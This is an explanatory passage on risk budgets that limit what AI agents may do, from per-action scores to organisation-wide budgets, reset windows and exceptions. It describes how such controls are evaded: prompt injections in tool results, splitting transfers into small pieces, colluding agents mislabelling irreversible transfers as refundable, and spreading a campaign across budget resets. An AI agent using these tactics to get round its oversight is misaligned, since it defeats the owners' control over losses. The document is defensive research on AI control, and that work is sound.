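Each action starts with a risk score of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on whether its severity is low, medium, high or critical. The system multiplies this score by factors for features such as irreversibility, and a language model then adjusts the result. Before that adjustment, reading a harmless file scores 0.4, so fifty reads would use up the standard budget of 20. An irreversible critical action aimed at an outside target scores at least 47.5, so the system would refuse it even at the start of a run.

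These numbers don't correspond to fixed amounts of money or probabilities. Pan and colleagues chose a budget of 20 after testing values from 5 to 10,000, and they offer no guarantee like CARB's. A team with much longer runs would need a different budget or lower costs for harmless actions.

Averaged over four models, the method cut the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results from 48.6% to 29.7%, without reducing performance when there was no attack. It used 2.34 times as much computation as an unprotected agent. In a separate test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it flagged 36.7% of harmless cases as risky and missed 3.9% of risky ones.

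Removing the budget check raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 from 48.4% to 81.3%, which is higher than the 69.8% with no defence. But the test without the check apparently had no limit at all, rather than a separate limit for each action, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sharing one budget across the run.

### A budget shared by many agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) extends the idea from one run to a whole organisation. The budget covers residual loss, which is the loss that remains after refunds, repairs and other recovery. Each action counts against the budget as the 95th percentile of its residual loss, also called its 95% value-at-risk.

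Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's example is a company whose agents order supplies. An average order loses 25% of its value after recovery, and the 95th percentile is 52%, so a $40,000 order costs $20,800 of budget. Before allowing the order, the system adds this charge to the balance of the agent, its workflow and the organisation. With some invented balances, the check might look like this:

| Account | Budget | Already charged | With the new order |
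|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $50,000 | $20,000 | $40,800 |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $85,000 | **$105,800** |
| Organisation | $250,000 | $190,000 | $210,800 |

The system would refuse the order because the workflow would go over its budget, even though the other two accounts have enough left. If all three had enough, the system would reserve the amount in all of them at once, so that two agents couldn't spend the same money. It would then confirm the charge if the order went through or release the amount if it didn't.

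Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the company with a $250,000 limit on unrecoverable loss. Each agent had a cap of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it could order. A sudden rise in a supplier's prices then led all the agents to buy at about the same time. The table gives the average loss as a multiple of the company's limit.

| Agents | Checks on single orders | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
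| 10 | Within the limit | 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the checks on single orders let the company exceed its loss limit in all 300 simulated runs, even though every order followed the rules. The shared budget kept the loss within the limit in all 300. The loss stopped at about half the limit because each order's charge against the budget was about twice its average loss.

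The shared budget also limited an attack that split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. Checks on single actions let the full amount through, but the budget allowed only $459,000, however small the pieces were. This is the expected result for an additive rule that passes the splitting test. But if each dollar transferred uses 52 cents of the budget, the $459,000 would use $239,000 of the $250,000 budget, leaving only $11,000 for honest work. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the stolen amount to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

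Automatically stopping all the agents once observed losses reached the limit was less effective. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if they were reported immediately. If reports were delayed by the length of the burst of buying, losses ended at 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already placed the orders by then.

### When the charges are wrong

The simulated budget held because its charges were correct. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested what happens when they are not:

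| Problem | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges were half the correct amount | 32% |
| The shared trigger also reduced recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Agents working together labelled final transfers as refundable | 77% |

In the second case, the average loss on an affected order rose from 25% to 75% of its value, but the charge stayed at 52%. A full budget allows about $481,000 of orders, which would lose $361,000 if every order lost 75%. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system reacted almost at once. With a delay of a tenth of the burst's length, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and with a delay of a fifth, the correction made no difference.

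Shared triggers are probably common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 public benchmark runs and found that when many runs contained the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. Attackers write such instructions to produce a particular action, so runs may be less likely to act alike in response to ordinary events.

False labels are easier to prevent, because the system can work out an action's type from the tool and the request it sends, without relying on the agent's description. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose charging any action that the system can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. But when charges were four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed spending went through.

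Even when each action's 95th-percentile charge is correct, the sum of the charges can misstate the risk of the run, because the 95th percentile of the total loss generally isn't the sum of the individual 95th percentiles. An action with a 4% chance of a huge loss and no loss otherwise has a charge of zero. This doesn't happen with orders that always lose part of their value, but it often does with actions that could leak or delete data.

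*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) handles this by dividing an error allowance among the actions. Suppose a team wants the total charges to cover the total loss with 95% probability over 100 actions. If the 5% allowance is split evenly, each charge has to cover its own action's loss with 99.95% probability. By the union bound, the chance that any charge is too small is at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. The action with a 4% chance of a huge loss now gets a large charge, because 4% exceeds the 0.05% allowed for each action.

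This guarantee doesn't require independence, but every charge has to be correct given what has already happened in the run. If the charges didn't account for a shared trigger, the guarantee would fail. Estimating a loss that occurs once in 2,000 actions also takes far more data than estimating the 95th percentile. Chen's system keeps the unused part of each charge instead of returning it to the budget, so agents run out of budget earlier than their actual losses would require.

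### Choosing the unit of account

The unit of account determines which actions share a risk budget. If the unit is the session, an agent can get a new budget by starting a new session, and many agents can multiply the total risk without any of them exceeding its limit.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, provides a way to calculate this. At each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely, take an action outside its permitted scope, or continue to another attempt. If e is the chance of an out-of-scope action at each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends in any way, the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk within ε is

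K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of an out-of-scope action and a 10% chance of ending the run harmlessly, the formula gives a cap of six attempts for a run-level risk limit of 5%. A limit of 10% or more would need no cap, because about nine out of ten runs would end harmlessly without one. The formula assumes that the chances stay the same throughout the run, but an agent that knows it has only one attempt left may behave differently.

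A limit that is reasonable for one agent can be far too loose for an organisation that runs many. An agent with six attempts has a 4.7% risk of at least one out-of-scope action. Across fifty such agents, the risk is 91% if their failures are independent, and could be anywhere from 4.7% to 100% if they are linked. To guarantee that the overall risk stays below 5% however the failures are linked, the organisation would have to limit each agent's risk to at most 0.1%, which even one attempt would exceed.

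A single total for the organisation has a different weakness, since one faulty workflow can use it up. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, another workflow then completed only 48% of its work. Limiting workflows to 60% of the organisation's budget raised this to 89%. Keeping balances at several levels takes more work but protects both the organisation and its teams.

The system also has to recognise when actions belong to the same account. Chen's system charges a refund to the same balance whether the agent pays it all at once or in five parts. It also keeps the threshold for a large refund the same, whatever the size of the budget. Otherwise, the agents of a team with a big budget could make large refunds without the checks meant for such refunds.

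Different harms may also need separate limits. When an agent pays an invoice, for example, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) notes that an error in the recipient's account matters far more than one in the description. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 fields and makes four mistakes, all in the 20 fields for recipient accounts. Its overall error rate is 0.4%, but 20% of the recipient accounts are wrong. The paper therefore gives each type of field its own threshold and risk budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler similarly suggest separate budgets for harms that have no common unit, such as lost money and exposed data.

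### Windows and resets

Most budgets refill after a period, or window, so that agents can keep working. If a budget of $250,000 a day resets at midnight, agents can use $250,000 just before midnight and another $250,000 just after. The alternatives are to refill the budget continuously or to count everything charged in the last 24 hours.

| Type of reset | Most the agents can use in two minutes | Most they can use in any 24 hours |
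|---|---|---|
| At midnight | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Continuous refill, up to $250,000 | About $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Rolling total for the last 24 hours | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Over a month, all three would allow a patient attacker at least $7.5 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested an attacker who spread a campaign over three windows, and resetting the budget each time let 72% of it through. A team could use a short window to limit sudden bursts and a longer one to limit slow campaigns, with limits of $250,000 a day and, say, $1 million a month. The longer window also has to be the right size. When the researchers replaced the resets with one longer budget of 1.5 times the limit, the new budget either cut off service or made no difference.

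*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes continuously refilling the budget an agent spends on access rights. An agent would start with few permissions, and any extra ones would use up budget by the minute, at a higher rate for more powerful permissions and for repeated requests. The agent would know the rates and could save budget by giving up access it no longer needed. The proposal is untested. Earlier versions for human staff had budgets that expired after each period, and their designers worried that people would use up the remainder before it expired.

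Limits on some risks shouldn't reset with time. A supplier order stops being a risk once the goods arrive, but an exposed medical record can't be made private again. If a privacy budget reset every morning, an agent could learn a little more about the same patients each day.

Parkinson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dangerous combinations of access. If an agent has read private data, their system keeps a record of that even after the agent loses access, because the information may still be in the agent's context. The record clears only when the system discards that context. Only the owner can start a new session, which happens when they assign a task. Sub-agents inherit the record, so the agent can't clear it by handing the work to another agent.

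### Lost work and exceptions

A tighter budget blocks more useful work. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget equal to the company's loss limit allowed all the routine orders before a burst of orders, but only 14% of the orders during it. A budget of half the loss limit still allowed 93% of routine orders. A budget of twice the loss limit let more of the burst through, but the company then exceeded its limit in 33% of runs. The worst disruption came after the burst, when routine orders had to wait for the next window because no budget was left.

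The right budget also depends on the work. Chen measured how much budget a system needed before it would allow half of the agents' consequential actions. Across four settings, including database changes, refunds and flight bookings, that budget ranged from 289 to 6,457 units. A team can replay its own logs with several budgets and compare the losses and blocked tasks, as CARB does with thresholds.

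Some blocked work will be urgent, so someone has to be able to grant exceptions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give this power to a separate authority, which charges approved actions to an exception account and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions per window restored order flow to 93% after the burst and added $75,000 of approved exposure.

Exceptions need their own limit too. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler count a run as over the loss limit only if unapproved actions took it over. An authority that approved every request would therefore keep the rate of such runs at zero while the company's losses grew. This is a realistic concern, since Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

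They also note that approvers rarely consider what the agent can already access or how often it has asked. They propose combining the requests into one when a budget runs out, which would at least let the owner judge the total. A company could also require that someone other than the person waiting for the task approve exceptions.
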